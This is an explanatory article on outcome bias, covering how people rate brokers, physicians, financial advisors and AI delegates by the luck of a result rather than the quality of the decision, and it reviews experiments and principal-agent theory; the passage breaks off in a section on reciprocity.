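# Outcome bias in how people rate the agents, advisors and AI delegates who act for them

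## What is outcome bias, and when is it a mistake to judge an agent by results?

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher or lower because of how it turned out, when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, often with stories about doctors and gamblers. It matters whenever people choose how to praise, pay or rehire someone who made a decision for them.

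A bakery owner is selling a delivery van through a broker. A buyer offers £9,000, but the broker refuses and holds out for £10,000. The broker knows that about six in ten buyers in this position come back and pay, and that a dealer will take the van for £8,000 if this one doesn't. The owner has read every message, so she knows this too. In one version, the buyer rings back that afternoon and pays £10,000. In the other, he walks away and the van goes to the dealer for £8,000. The broker made the same decision in both versions, and it was reasonable, because six chances in ten of £10,000 and four in ten of £8,000 average out at £9,200, slightly more than the offer. An owner who badly needed a certain £9,000 might have wanted the broker to accept it, but then she should want that in both versions. If she gives the broker five stars in the first version and two in the second, she is taking three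 stars off the broker's rating because of what the buyer did.

Economists would call the owner the principal, the person who bears the result of a decision made for her. The broker is her agent, the person or system that decides on her behalf. The decision is the refusal, and the result is the price the van eventually sold for. Her rating is a before-results rating if she knows only the decision when she gives it, and an after-results rating if she also knows the result.

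An agent can also be an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or transacts for a user, who is then the principal. Developers can shape such a system through feedback training, which adjusts the model to produce more of what raters score highly. If the raters are users who already know whether the deal succeeded, their scores may reflect luck as well as the system's decisions. This last point is an inference, since the direct evidence is mostly about human agents.

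### What counts as a bias

The usual definition comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They say people show outcome bias when they use results to evaluate a decision in a way that is "irrelevant to the true quality of the decision". They did not think that taking account of results was a bias in itself.

Baron and Hershey sort information about the possible results and their odds by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the evaluator knows afterwards, and joint information is what both have. The result is judge information, since the decision maker could not have used it. Actor information makes outcome bias hard to prove, because an evaluator can reasonably use the result to guess at what the decision maker knew. For example, if a broker noticed something about a buyer and the owner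 never heard about it, the owner can guess at it from how the deal went. To rule this out, the experimenter has to give the evaluator everything relevant that the decision maker knew, and then add the result. If ratings still change with the result, they are biased. Baron and Hershey ran five experiments this way and found that ratings did change with the result.

They mostly asked about the quality of the thinking and avoided asking who was "responsible". People can have decent reasons for punishing a careless driver more when the crash is worse. For instance, it is usually hard to find out what the driver knew, and such a rule may set a clearer precedent for others. These reasons don't imply that the driver with the worse crash made the worse decision.

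In 1992, Hershey and Baron applied the same standard to other researchers, arguing that work on "judgment by outcomes" had not shown that such judgment was a bias. Lipshitz replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* (1995) that one can study the phenomenon without settling that question. That is true, but anyone who wants to know whether ratings mislead has to settle whether judging by outcomes is a bias.

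### Hindsight bias is a different mistake

Hindsight bias is believing, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the owner thought beforehand that the buyer had a four in ten chance of walking away. If he does walk away and she becomes sure that anyone could have predicted it, she is mistaken about the odds. Outcome bias is a mistake about the broker, which she can make even if she remembers the four in ten.

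Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, distinguish hindsight bias, a cognitive effect, from outcome bias, an evaluative one. When a patient dies in a risky operation, hindsight bias leads an observer to exaggerate how foreseeable the death was, while outcome bias leads an observer to think worse of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon.

Hindsight bias can contribute to outcome bias when a bad result makes the risk seem greater in retrospect, and the decision therefore seems reckless. In ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, reported in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń found that harmful outcomes made harm seem more probable in retrospect, which led people to assign more blame. Blank and colleagues tested for the same process in a survey about the 2012 London Olympics and did not find it.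 About two weeks after the Games closed, they began asking people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's decision to choose London was. Among the 282 people with usable answers, those who thought the Games were more successful also rated the decision more highly (correlations of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany). Perceived foreseeability had a separate effect on ratings of the decision, but it did not explain the effect of perceived success.

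This helps to separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, though it doesn't show that either is an error. Respondents had not sat in on the committee's deliberations, so a good Games gave them some evidence of a good choice. Whether one effect leads to the other or the two occur independently probably varies from case to case, as Blank and colleagues also expect. When rating an agent, a principal who has the odds in writing has much less room for hindsight bias but just as much room for outcome bias.

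### The case for judging by results

Most principals hire someone, go back to their own work without reading every message, and hear later how it went. The result is evidence about the agent's decisions, and sometimes the only evidence they will get. Baron and Hershey agree that someone who knows nothing about a space-shuttle accident except that it happened can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. Judging by results is even more reasonable when agents have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

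One result can be weak evidence of whether a broker is careful. Suppose half of all brokers are careful and half are careless, and that careful brokers get a good result 70% of the time and careless ones 50%. The owner picked a broker at random and knows only that the van sold well. Out of 100 brokers, 35 of the 50 careful ones and 25 of the 50 careless ones would get a good result. Since 35 of those 60 good results come from careful brokers, the probability that hers is careful rises from 50% to 35/60, or about 58%. A bad result would have lowered it to 15/40, or 37.5%.

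This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the chance of the result if the broker is careful divided by its chance if the broker is careless, which here is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Prior odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 7 to 5, the same 58%. If each result is a separate draw, five good ones in a row would raise the owner's estimate that the broker is careful to about 84%. So she is right to think a little better of a broker after one success and a good deal better after a run of them.

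Lawyers have the same argument about juries. In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin defends the use of outcomes in court, arguing that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do. In one of the cases, *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. The majority of the appeal court kept that fact from the jury, reasoning that jurors should not know more than the officer had known. The dissenting judges pointed out that the jurors had not seen the movement, and that knowing whether the driver had a weapon could help them judge what kind of movement he made and whether to believe the officer's account of it. The dissenters look right on the question of evidence, because even jurors who knew the driver was unarmed would know much less than the officer about how he had moved.

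In economics, Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) gives a more formal version. It considers a principal who cannot see her agent's effort and must base his pay on what she can see, such as a payoff that depends on both effort and chance. A flat wage would protect a risk-averse agent from bad luck but give him no reason to work, so she ties his pay to the payoff, accepting that he will sometimes suffer for bad luck. Holmström proved that a second signal, such as a supervisor's note, can improve the contract if and only if it gives information about what the agent did beyond what the payoff provides. Such a signal has some value however noisy it is, as long as it costs nothing to collect and use.

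This is the informativeness principle: pay should depend on every signal that carries extra information about the agent's effort. It has a reputation, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, as the most robust result in the whole literature on hidden effort. In symbols, write *e* for the effort, *x* for the first signal and *y* for the second. The second signal is worthless exactly when

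f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

The last term contains no *e*. Given *x*, every value of *y* is just as likely whatever the agent did.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), works through a version of the model with only two levels of effort, in which the best pay scheme depends on the result solely through the likelihood ratio. The agent gets a bonus when the result is more likely under high effort and a penalty when it is more likely under low effort, as if the principal were a statistician trying to infer what he had done. Holmström calls this "quite surprising", because the principal already knows which effort a rational agent will choose under the contract she offered. Paying by results gives him a reason to work, but she learns nothing about his effort from the result. This is a separate defence of judging by results, and it would hold even for a principal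 who drew no conclusions from them. But it too applies only when she can't observe the agent's effort. If she can, she can base his pay on that and doesn't need the result to motivate him.

The principle also means that some results should not count. Holmström gives the example of insurance against break-ins, where the customer can make a break-in less likely but can't affect how much damage it does. The best policy charges the customer a fixed deductible after a break-in and covers the rest of the loss, however large. The deductible is fixed because a break-in is evidence about the customer's precautions, but the size of the damage adds no further evidence. In his 1979 paper, Holmström similarly holds farm workers blameless when a natural disaster destroys the crop.

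### When the principal has seen the decision

The owner who has read every message and knows the odds may still be unsure whether her broker is careful in general, and put the chance at 50%. Whether a careful or a careless broker refuses this £9,000, the buyer is the same and will agree to pay more six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6/0.6 = 1, and her estimate stays at 50% whether the buyer pays or walks away. Careful brokers did better in the earlier example because they made better decisions on the whole. Once she knows the decision, she has already accounted for that advantage. In the formula above, the decision is *x* and the result is *y*.

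The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a good objection to this in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, arguing that it is often rational to think an event was more predictable after learning that it happened. One familiar reason is that the event is a clue to what the people on the spot knew, though this doesn't apply when we already have full information. Another reason applies even then. A person can have all the evidence and still be unsure how strongly it supports a conclusion, and learning that the conclusion is true is a clue to that as well. In Hedden's example, someone half remembers a statistical formula. One version gives a 0.999 probability that a person exposed to some chemical will get a cancer, and the other gives 0.001. On learning that the person did get it, anyone would lean towards the first version.

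The same thing can happen with the van. Suppose the owner and the broker have only a folder of the buyer's emails to go on, not the six-in-ten figure. The owner has read them all, but she can't tell whether a good reader would put the chance of his paying at 80% or at 40%, and she thinks the two equally likely. That averages to 60%, so the refusal still looks worth £9,200. Then the buyer backs out. This was three times as likely if the chance of his paying was 40% (60% against 20%), so she should now think it 75% likely that 40% was the right figure. Her estimate of the chance that he would pay drops to 50%, and the refusal looks worth £9,000, exactly what the buyer had offered. The result has rightly lowered her opinion of the refusal, even though she saw everything the broker saw.

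So full information has to include the odds as well as the decision and the facts behind it. Experimenters can supply the odds with dice or stated percentages. In real negotiations the odds are hardly ever known, and a principal who revises her view a little after seeing the result may be doing nothing wrong. But the revision should be roughly proportionate to the evidence. Hedden accepts that people can revise too much. In the example, one walkout changed the assessment of the refusal from slightly better than accepting to exactly as good, which would hardly justify cutting a rating from five stars to two.

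The revision also has to be about the agent. Baron and Hershey point out that someone drawing cards from a deck whose contents are unknown learns about the deck with each draw, while someone drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back each time learns nothing. When a buyer walks away, the owner and broker may both learn something about the market for vans that they should use next time. But that is no reason to rate the broker lower if he couldn't have learned it from the folder beforehand.

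A principal has good reason to let a result change her rating of a decision only if she learns something about the decision from that result. She usually does if she never saw the work or had no idea of the odds. If she already had the decision, the facts and the odds in front of her, she learns nothing new about the decision, and changing her rating because of the result is outcome bias.

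## Do people rate the same decision differently after good and bad luck?

In controlled experiments, they usually do. When the decision and the odds are the same, average ratings go up after good luck, down after bad luck, or both. The size of the effect varies a lot, and in some of the earliest data nearly half of the individual ratings did not change.

### Surgeons and gamblers

In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania each read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Each student read one version in which the operation succeeds and, elsewhere in the list, another in which the man dies. The students rated the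 decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), after a reminder to evaluate "the quality of thinking that went into it".

The students gave the physician's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs, higher after a failure in 9%, and the same in 46%. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

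In some cases, the decision being rated came well before the result. A physician chose between two diagnostic tests, which were equally good after accounting for how serious their different errors were, and then operated based on what the test showed. The students had to rate only the choice of test. When the test pointed to one of the two diseases, their ratings averaged −0.07 if the operation succeeded and −1.30 if it failed.

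Readers of these stories might suspect that the physician knew more than they were told. A roulette wheel leaves less room for this suspicion, so Baron and Hershey also gave 40 students a set of gambles and told them to assume that a fair wheel settled each one. In one, a man can choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across the four pairs of gambles of this kind, winning raised the average rating by 9.9 points.

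The students also learned what would have happened if the man had chosen differently. When he took the certain $200, their ratings averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won, although he went home with $200 either way. On average, the forgone outcome (what the option he didn't choose would have yielded) changed ratings by 5.0 points, about half as much as the actual result did. Similarly, if the van owner's broker had accepted the £9,000 and she later heard that the buyer would have paid £10,000, she might think less of a decision she had been happy with.

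A principal also has to decide whether to use the same agent again. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, 29 students rated physicians' decisions and then predicted each physician's future competence on a scale from 0 (the least competent in the United States) to 100 (the most competent), imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a physician. The instructions said that the physician decided for the patient but never performed the operation, so a death could not be a sign of poor surgery. Predicted competence was still 3.4 points higher after good results, even though Baron and Hershey excluded students who thought that results should count. The effect was small, and 62% of the paired predictions were identical.

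The last of the five experiments came closest to testing whether people would rehire an agent. The participants were 111 students in a class Baron taught on thinking and decision making. Each imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win them $20 each, and a black card nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". The student chose each deck once, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after reading this, the participants said whether they would let that student make two more choices for them, under terms ranging from receiving $5 to paying $5.

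Most of the 111 people, 67 in all, did not change their answers. But of the 56 who read about two wins, 18 became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. Of the 55 who read about two losses, five became more willing and 20 became less willing.

When the other student started with the mystery deck and drew a red card, that deck now seemed likelier to contain a lot of red cards, so the student had good reason to stay with it but switched anyway. After a black card, switching was sensible. The loser had therefore made the better decisions, yet participants became keener on the winner (13 more willing, one less) and less keen on the loser (three more willing, 12 less). Each participant read only one version, so nobody could have got the idea that results mattered by comparing two cases that differed only in their results.

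### What people say about whether results should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should have taken the results into account. Seven said no, although they had given higher ratings after good results, and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not taken results into account at all, but their average ratings were between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher for successes.

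Eight people is very few, and the whole experiment had only 20. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 online workers in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They registered their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Each person read only one version and had to answer four questions about it correctly before giving a rating. In some versions the physician decided to operate, and in others the patient decided for himself.

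On the same scale from −3 to 3, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The patient's averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large effects. The figures for these cases in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21, but the two sets are not strictly comparable, because the students in that study rated both versions and could repeat their first rating. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one scenario, which may happen to produce a strong effect.

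People rated the physician and the patient about equally after a success, but rated the physician lower after a failure. Baron and Hershey had also found a somewhat larger effect for physicians than for patients. People may therefore judge a decision more by its result when it is made for someone else. This is weak evidence, because people may also have assumed that a physician could tell how risky the operation was for this patient, despite the single figure of 8%.

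Aiyer and colleagues asked everyone whether they should take the outcome into account, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they still showed outcome bias, rating the decision at 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure (*d* = 0.64). With so few people the estimate is rough, and the true *d* could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

However, the average answer was above 4 in all four groups. Most of these people apparently thought that results should count, which almost none of the students in 1988 had. Perhaps some thought the question was about weighing possible outcomes, as any sensible decision maker would. When people explained their ratings in their own words, only 116 of 705 (counted before the last exclusions) cited the outcome. But some probably meant what they said, and an instruction to ignore the result would do more than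 remind them of what they already believed.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested an even larger sample in *Twin-2K-500*. They included a version of the bypass case in a 500-question survey designed for building simulations of individual people. The 2,058 people who finished were Americans recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Their ratings of the decision averaged 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. When the same people read the same version again some weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The stated risk of death seems to have been 8% in the success version and only 2% in the failure version. If so, people gave the clearly better decision the lower rating.

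### Clients and their financial advisors

None of these surgery experiments included raters who knew the decision but not the result, so they cannot show whether good luck raised the ratings, bad luck lowered them, or both. The raters also had no money at stake. Three experiments on investing, published together in 2021, filled most of these gaps.

The first experiment took place at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, with 67 pairs of students. In each pair, one student, the agent, divided 100 points belonging to the other, the principal, between a safe asset, which kept its value, and a risky one. The risky asset had a one in three chance of returning three and a half times the amount invested, and otherwise lost all of it. If the agent invested 60 points in the risky asset, for example, the principal ended up with either 250 points or 40. The principal could then reward the agent with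 between 0 and 100 points from a separate 100 she had received for this purpose, and she kept the rest.

All the principals saw how much the agent had invested. In 33 pairs they also saw the draw before choosing the reward, and in 34 pairs they saw it only afterwards. The same two people played five rounds together, so a principal could use the reward to encourage more caution or more risk. Knowing the draw didn't help with that, because the draw had nothing to do with what the agent would do next.

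Principals who had seen the draw paid the agent an average of 28.8 points after a lucky one and 10.5 after an unlucky one. Those who paid before the draw, and so couldn't have known its result, paid an average of 18.7 points when it turned out lucky and 18.9 when it didn't. Among principals who had seen the draw, each extra point the agent invested raised the payment by about half a point after a win, but the amount invested made no clear difference after a loss. When the five rounds were analysed separately, the effect of luck was statistically significant in only three.

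The rewards may have reflected more than principals' judgments of the agent. Someone who has just won 150 points might share some of them out of generosity or a sense of fairness, whatever she thinks of the decision. Simple generosity doesn't explain the whole pattern, because principals who had lost more did not pay less. Still, a measure that involves no sharing is better.

The researchers therefore asked 297 American online workers to imagine an advisor investing $10,000 for them at the same odds. The advisor put either $1,500 or $8,500 into the risky asset. The cautious investment would end at $13,750 after a win or $8,500 after a loss, and the bold one at $31,250 or $1,500. About 50 people read each version. Those who learned the result rated their satisfaction with the outcome and with the advisor's decision separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7, so they could rate the outcome high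 and the decision low.

Satisfaction with the outcome naturally followed the outcome: 6.24 after a win and 3.38 after a loss for the cautious investment, and 6.58 and 1.35 for the bold one. But satisfaction with the decision moved too:

| Amount in the risky asset | Result unknown | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 4.39 | 5.58 | 4.54 |
| $8,500 | 2.39 | 4.85 | 1.73 |

People who didn't know the result strongly disliked the bold investment. People who knew it had paid off rated it 4.85, higher than the cautious investment was rated by people who didn't know its result. Asking separate questions about the decision and the outcome helped somewhat, in that luck moved ratings of the decision less than ratings of the outcome, but it did not come close to removing the effect.

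One defence of these raters is that they may not have known how much risk they wanted until they saw what it brought them. So in the third experiment, at Heidelberg in Germany, principals had to state their preference in advance. They first stated what share of a person's wealth they thought each of five investment strategies implied, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and then requested one. Agents saw the request and invested up to €10 for the principal at the same odds as before. Principals then saw their own request, the amount invested, the result and their payoff, and sent the agent one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the investment decision.

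The experiment produced 162 of these messages. On a scale from −2 to 2, the averages were:

| | Lucky draw | Unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent followed the request | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent did not follow it | 1.1 | −0.2 |

Agents who ignored the request and got lucky received higher ratings than agents who followed it and got unlucky. Good luck raised ratings by 1.0 points for agents who followed the request and 1.3 points for those who didn't. Following the request raised ratings by 0.8 points after bad luck and 0.5 points after good luck, but the 0.5-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

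The comparison between the lucky disobedient agents and the unlucky obedient ones is based on 26 people in one group and 49 in the other. It also depends on the researchers' definition of obedience, which they didn't tell the principals. They counted an agent as obedient if the investment fell within the range that the principal had attached to the label. A principal who had asked for "balanced" and saw a slightly larger investment than she had in mind may not have thought of it as disobedience, so some of the apparent tolerance could be for near misses. The effect of luck within each row doesn't have this problem, because the draw was random whatever the agent had done.

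### Why good luck mattered more here

In the online experiment, wins changed ratings more than losses did. A win raised the rating of the cautious decision by 1.19 points and that of the bold one by 2.46, while a loss lowered the bold decision's rating by 0.66 and left the cautious one's unchanged. The Tilburg rewards rose by 9.9 points after a win and fell by 8.3 after a loss, though the difference in size between the rise and the fall could easily be chance. Earlier experiments, including one where people rewarded others for choosing lotteries on their behalf, found that bad results had a greater effect than good ones.

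The researchers suggest that people rely on whichever is easier to justify, the decision or the result. A client can excuse a reckless investment that won by pointing to the money, and can still say after a loss that investing $1,500 was sensible. This explanation fits the table well, but the researchers thought of it only after seeing the pattern, which they had not expected, so it needs a new test.

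Another possible explanation is that the bold investment's rating started at 2.39 on a scale that stops at 1, so a loss could not have lowered it by much. This can't explain why the cautious investment's rating held up, since it could have fallen by more than three points.

The odds may also have mattered. The risky asset lost two times in three, so someone rating the decision beforehand probably already had a loss in mind. Suppose her rating before the result is an average of the ratings she would give after a win and after a loss, weighted by their chances. It is then twice as close to the rating after a loss as to the rating after a win, so a win moves it twice as far as a loss does. In the bypass case, 92% of patients survive, so by the same reasoning a death should move ratings much more than a success.

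This is conjecture, and it doesn't fit the numbers exactly. For the bold investment, a win moved the rating almost four times as far as a loss, while in Tilburg the two effects were nearly equal. The conjecture would be easy to test by running the same experiment with a risky asset that usually pays off. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to conclude that people generally reward lucky agents more than they penalize unlucky ones.

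### Bonuses and the agreed right choice

Principals might be more justified in relying on the result if people had no shared view of which lottery an agent should choose for someone else. Mukherjee and Tracy (2022), in *Agency, Benevolence and Justice*, tested whether people share such a view before letting any principals set bonuses. They asked 120 online participants, called judges, how socially appropriate it would be for an agent to pick each lottery in a pair for another person, and whether the choice deserved reward or punishment. Judges could earn $3 by matching the most common answer to a question, which gave them a reason to report what people in general would think.

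The judges agreed to a fair extent. On average, 30% gave the most common answer about appropriateness and 37% gave the most common answer about reward. An even split across the seven possible answers would have put 14% on each.

In one pair of lotteries, each had a 75% chance of paying its larger prize. One paid $1.15 or $0.15, and the other paid $0.90 or $0.10. The second lottery is dominated, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never higher than the first lottery's and is sometimes lower. The most common answer was a moderate reward for an agent who swapped the principal's dominated lottery for the better one, and a slight punishment for an agent who did the reverse.

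Mukherjee and Tracy then had 240 principals set real bonuses for real agents. The bonus started at $0.60, and principals could change it to anything between $0 and $1.20 in steps of $0.20, paying four cents per step. They raised the bonus by about one step for every extra dollar the lottery paid. The judges' view of the agent's choice had no detectable effect on the bonus after controlling for the payout.

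Before they saw the draw, the principals had to state what bonus they would give for each of the two possible results, and most of them kept to it afterwards. They had planned to pay more for good luck, so the higher bonuses were not simply an impulsive reaction to the result. Those who changed their minds raised the bonus more often than they lowered it.

Principals may have given the decision some weight, even though it had no detectable effect on bonuses. The agents tended to make choices that the judges approved of, so relatively few principals had a bad choice to punish. The estimates are also imprecise. In the calculation that left out the payout, a choice that the judges rated one point higher went with a bonus about half a step larger, but the margin of error included zero. The evidence that principals gave weight to the draw is much stronger.

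Another 240 judges rated the same choices after learning the result, and their ratings reflected both the result and the choice. When an agent switched to a lottery that could pay $1.05 or lose $0.30, the most common rating was a moderate reward if it paid and a slight punishment if it lost. The ratings also closely followed those of the judges who hadn't known the result, rising by about 0.8 points for each additional point those judges gave. An extra dollar of payout added between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

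People with no stake in the draw therefore seem to have given the decision more weight than the principals did. The comparison is loose, because the judges were guessing at common opinion and the principals were spending their own money. But it matters for anyone who collects ratings from clients or users, because the outcome affects those raters.

### Small stakes and simple lotteries

The amounts of money were small. Principals in Tilburg could give or keep at most €1 a round. Participants earned about €8 on average there and about €12 in Heidelberg. The largest prize in any of Mukherjee and Tracy's lotteries was $1.80, and the advisor with $10,000 was imaginary, so raters had no money at stake. It isn't clear whether larger sums would increase or reduce the bias. A client with her savings at stake has more reason to think carefully about whether the advisor chose well, but she will also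 be more upset if she loses the money.

Nearly all the participants were students or people who take online surveys. Toubia and colleagues recruited a broader cross-section of Americans online, and the bypass result held in that sample. The investment experiments had no comparable sample, and none of their participants were choosing between professional advisors they had hired. Mukherjee and Tracy told participants only that one person was deciding for another, without using the word "agent". They note that a more specific description of the job might have changed what people thought appropriate, and perhaps how much that mattered to them.

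The odds in these experiments were known, which is rarely true of the work people delegate. The relationships were also short. Even in Tilburg they lasted only five rounds, too few to show whether a principal who watches the same agent win and lose many times would learn to discount luck.

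## Why does luck sway people who saw the decision?

A principal who has seen her agent's decision and knows the odds learns nothing more about him from a chance outcome, so it is odd that she rewards or punishes him for it. There are five main explanations. She may be carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where she can usually learn something about people from their results. She may be comparing what she got with what the other option would have given her. She may be sharing her winnings. She may be returning a favour to whoever happened to bring her a good result. Or she may be doing it deliberately, because agents who are held responsible for results try harder.

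Several of these explanations could be true of the same person, and some predict similar behaviour. Their predictions differ most clearly when the agent chooses the safe option, so luck makes no difference to what the principal receives.

### Blame for a die roll

In *Why Blame?* (2013), Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini paired students at the University of Minnesota. In each of ten rounds, one student, the agent, chose between a sure sum and a lottery on behalf of the other, the principal. One choice was between $9 for certain and a one in four chance of $30. The experimenters then threw a four-sided die in front of everyone, which made it clear that the agent had no influence on the result. The principal found out how the lottery had gone even if her agent had turned it down.

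The principal could then divide up to $15 between her agent and another agent picked at random. Whatever she didn't give away went back to the experimenters. If a bad result merely put her in a bad mood, she would presumably give less to both.

There were 114 principals, who made 1,140 of these divisions. They gave roughly these amounts on average:

| Agent chose | Lottery result | To the agent | To the third party |
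|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | Would have lost | $10.17 | $2.94 |
| Sure sum | Would have won | $8.32 | $4.90 |
| Lottery | Won | $12.24 | $1.96 |
| Lottery | Lost | $4.22 | $6.82 |

The stakes and odds differed between rounds, so Gurdal and colleagues also adjusted for the principal's payoff and for how good the choice had looked beforehand. After these adjustments, agents who chose the lottery got $4.42 more if it won than if it lost. Agents who chose the sure sum got $1.67 less if the lottery would have won than if it would have lost.

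The $1.67 is harder to explain away. The principal paid the agent less when the option he had turned down would have done better, even though he had made the same choice and she had the same money however the die fell. She also gave the third party $1.83 more, so she was not giving everyone less.

Principals also paid more for better decisions, about 49 cents for every dollar by which the chosen option was worth more than the other before the outcome was known.

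Principals might have been using the $15 to report their feelings, since giving it away cost them nothing. Gurdal and colleagues therefore recruited another 250 students and charged principals either a dollar or 33 cents for each dollar they gave. Principals gave less, but agents who had chosen the sure sum still received $0.79 less at the one-dollar price and $1.07 less at the 33-cent price when the lottery would have won. The effect was, if anything, somewhat stronger after the tenth of the 25 rounds.

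### A habit from ordinary life

Gurdal and colleagues think the principals responded as if they were in a more familiar situation, where an agent can look into the options before he chooses and the principal can't see how hard he looked. They take this idea from the game theorist Roger Myerson, who conjectured that people treat an unfamiliar strategic situation as the nearest familiar one.

If a principal pays her agent only according to whether he chooses the lottery or the sure sum, he won't look into the options, because that takes effort and never earns him anything. To give him a reason to look, she has to pay him more when his choice turns out well, either because he took the lottery and it won or because he took the sure sum and the lottery would have lost. In the simplest version of the model, he gets nothing otherwise. The table shows this pattern, though the students were much more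 generous to agents whose choices turned out badly than the model predicts.

The model also says how large the two rewards should be relative to each other. If *p* is the lottery's chance of winning, then

reward for a winning lottery / reward for avoiding a losing one = (1 − p) / p

If a lottery has a one in four chance of winning, the agent should get three times as much for choosing a winning lottery as for avoiding a losing one, such as $3 and $1. An agent who hasn't investigated the lottery can then expect 75 cents whichever option he picks, so he gains nothing by always playing safe or always gambling.

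It would be surprising if students had worked this out, but in the main experiment the ratio did fall as the lottery's chance of winning rose. When principals had to pay, the evidence of such a fall was weak in one version and absent in the other. Gurdal and colleagues point out that relief at escaping a probable loss could produce the same pattern, so even the main experiment's result is only weak support for their explanation in particular.

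The 25 rounds are a bigger problem for the habit explanation. Principals should have paid less attention to the die as they got used to a game in which the agent had nothing to hide, but they didn't. This evidence is perhaps not strong, because principals got no feedback that they had misjudged their agents, and a habit could easily survive 25 rounds without it.

### What the other option would have paid

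A simpler reading of the same payments is that the principals compared what they had with what they could have had and held the agent responsible for the difference. This is close to regret, except that somebody else made the choice. Baron and Hershey's students did something similar when they thought less of a man for taking a guaranteed $200 if the gamble he turned down would have won.

Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, writes the idea as a formula. The principal's opinion of a choice is a mixture of two comparisons:

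opinion = λ × (what it paid − what the other option would have paid) + (1 − λ) × (what it was worth beforehand − what the other option was worth)

The outcome weight, λ, runs from 0 for someone who ignores the result to 1 for someone who considers only the result. When the van owner's broker refused £9,000, refusing was worth £200 more than accepting. If the buyer then walks away, the refusal leaves the owner £1,000 worse off than accepting would have. Her rating of the refusal, in pounds, is then −1,000λ + 200(1 − λ), which is negative whenever λ is more than one sixth. She can therefore give just under five sixths of the weight to the decision itself and still rate a good refusal as a bad one.

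The Minnesota principals also responded to their own payoff. With the forgone outcome held constant, they still paid about 20 cents more for each extra dollar they received. But the comparison with the forgone outcome accounts for the $1.67, which the principal's own payoff alone cannot explain.

Perhaps people hold a disappointing outcome against an agent because they misread their own feelings. Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2022), in *Learning with misattribution of reference dependence*, model a person who is elated or disappointed relative to what she expected, and who mistakes that feeling for part of the outcome's intrinsic value. An owner who is disappointed about a van and concludes that she has a poor broker would be making a similar mistake. Their model is about outcomes, though, so extending it to agents is a guess.

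The habit may also work through this comparison. In the model where the agent can investigate his options, the best contract bases his pay on the same comparison, and Gurdal and colleagues suggest that blame is the emotional expression of such a contract. If they are right, the two explanations describe one process, and experiments that vary only luck will not separate them.

### Sharing the winnings

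Some of the Tilburg rewards may have been simple generosity after a win. A principal who has just lost may feel she can't afford to give much, or may want to even out what she and the agent take home.

None of these motives explains the $1.67, since the principal was equally rich either way. They also don't explain the ratings of the imaginary advisor, since there was no money to share.

de Oliveira, Smith and Spraggon (2017), in *Reward the lucky?*, tested the question with real bonuses. One player made an investment for another, who said how much she would give him after each possible result. In a control version, chance alone produced the results. A principal who only wanted to share her winnings or even out incomes would give the same amount whether the other player had decided anything or not.

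Principals tended to give smaller bonuses to players who had made the decision, especially the unlucky ones, which looks like blame. However, they did not give lucky agents more. Principals in the Tilburg experiment did, and the two results are hard to reconcile.

Principals who were more comfortable with risk were less likely to leave a deciding agent with nothing, but attitude to risk made no such difference in the control version. So principals who refused to pay were probably in part judging the investment. Sharing may well explain part of the bonuses, including some of those 20 cents on the dollar, but it can't be the main reason that unlucky agents lose out.

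### Paying back a good result

People often respond to kindness with kindness and to harm with harm, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Economists call this reciprocity, and usually assume that it depends at least partly on what the other person did or intended. But a principal might also reward or punish an agent for the result itself, whoever or whatever caused it.

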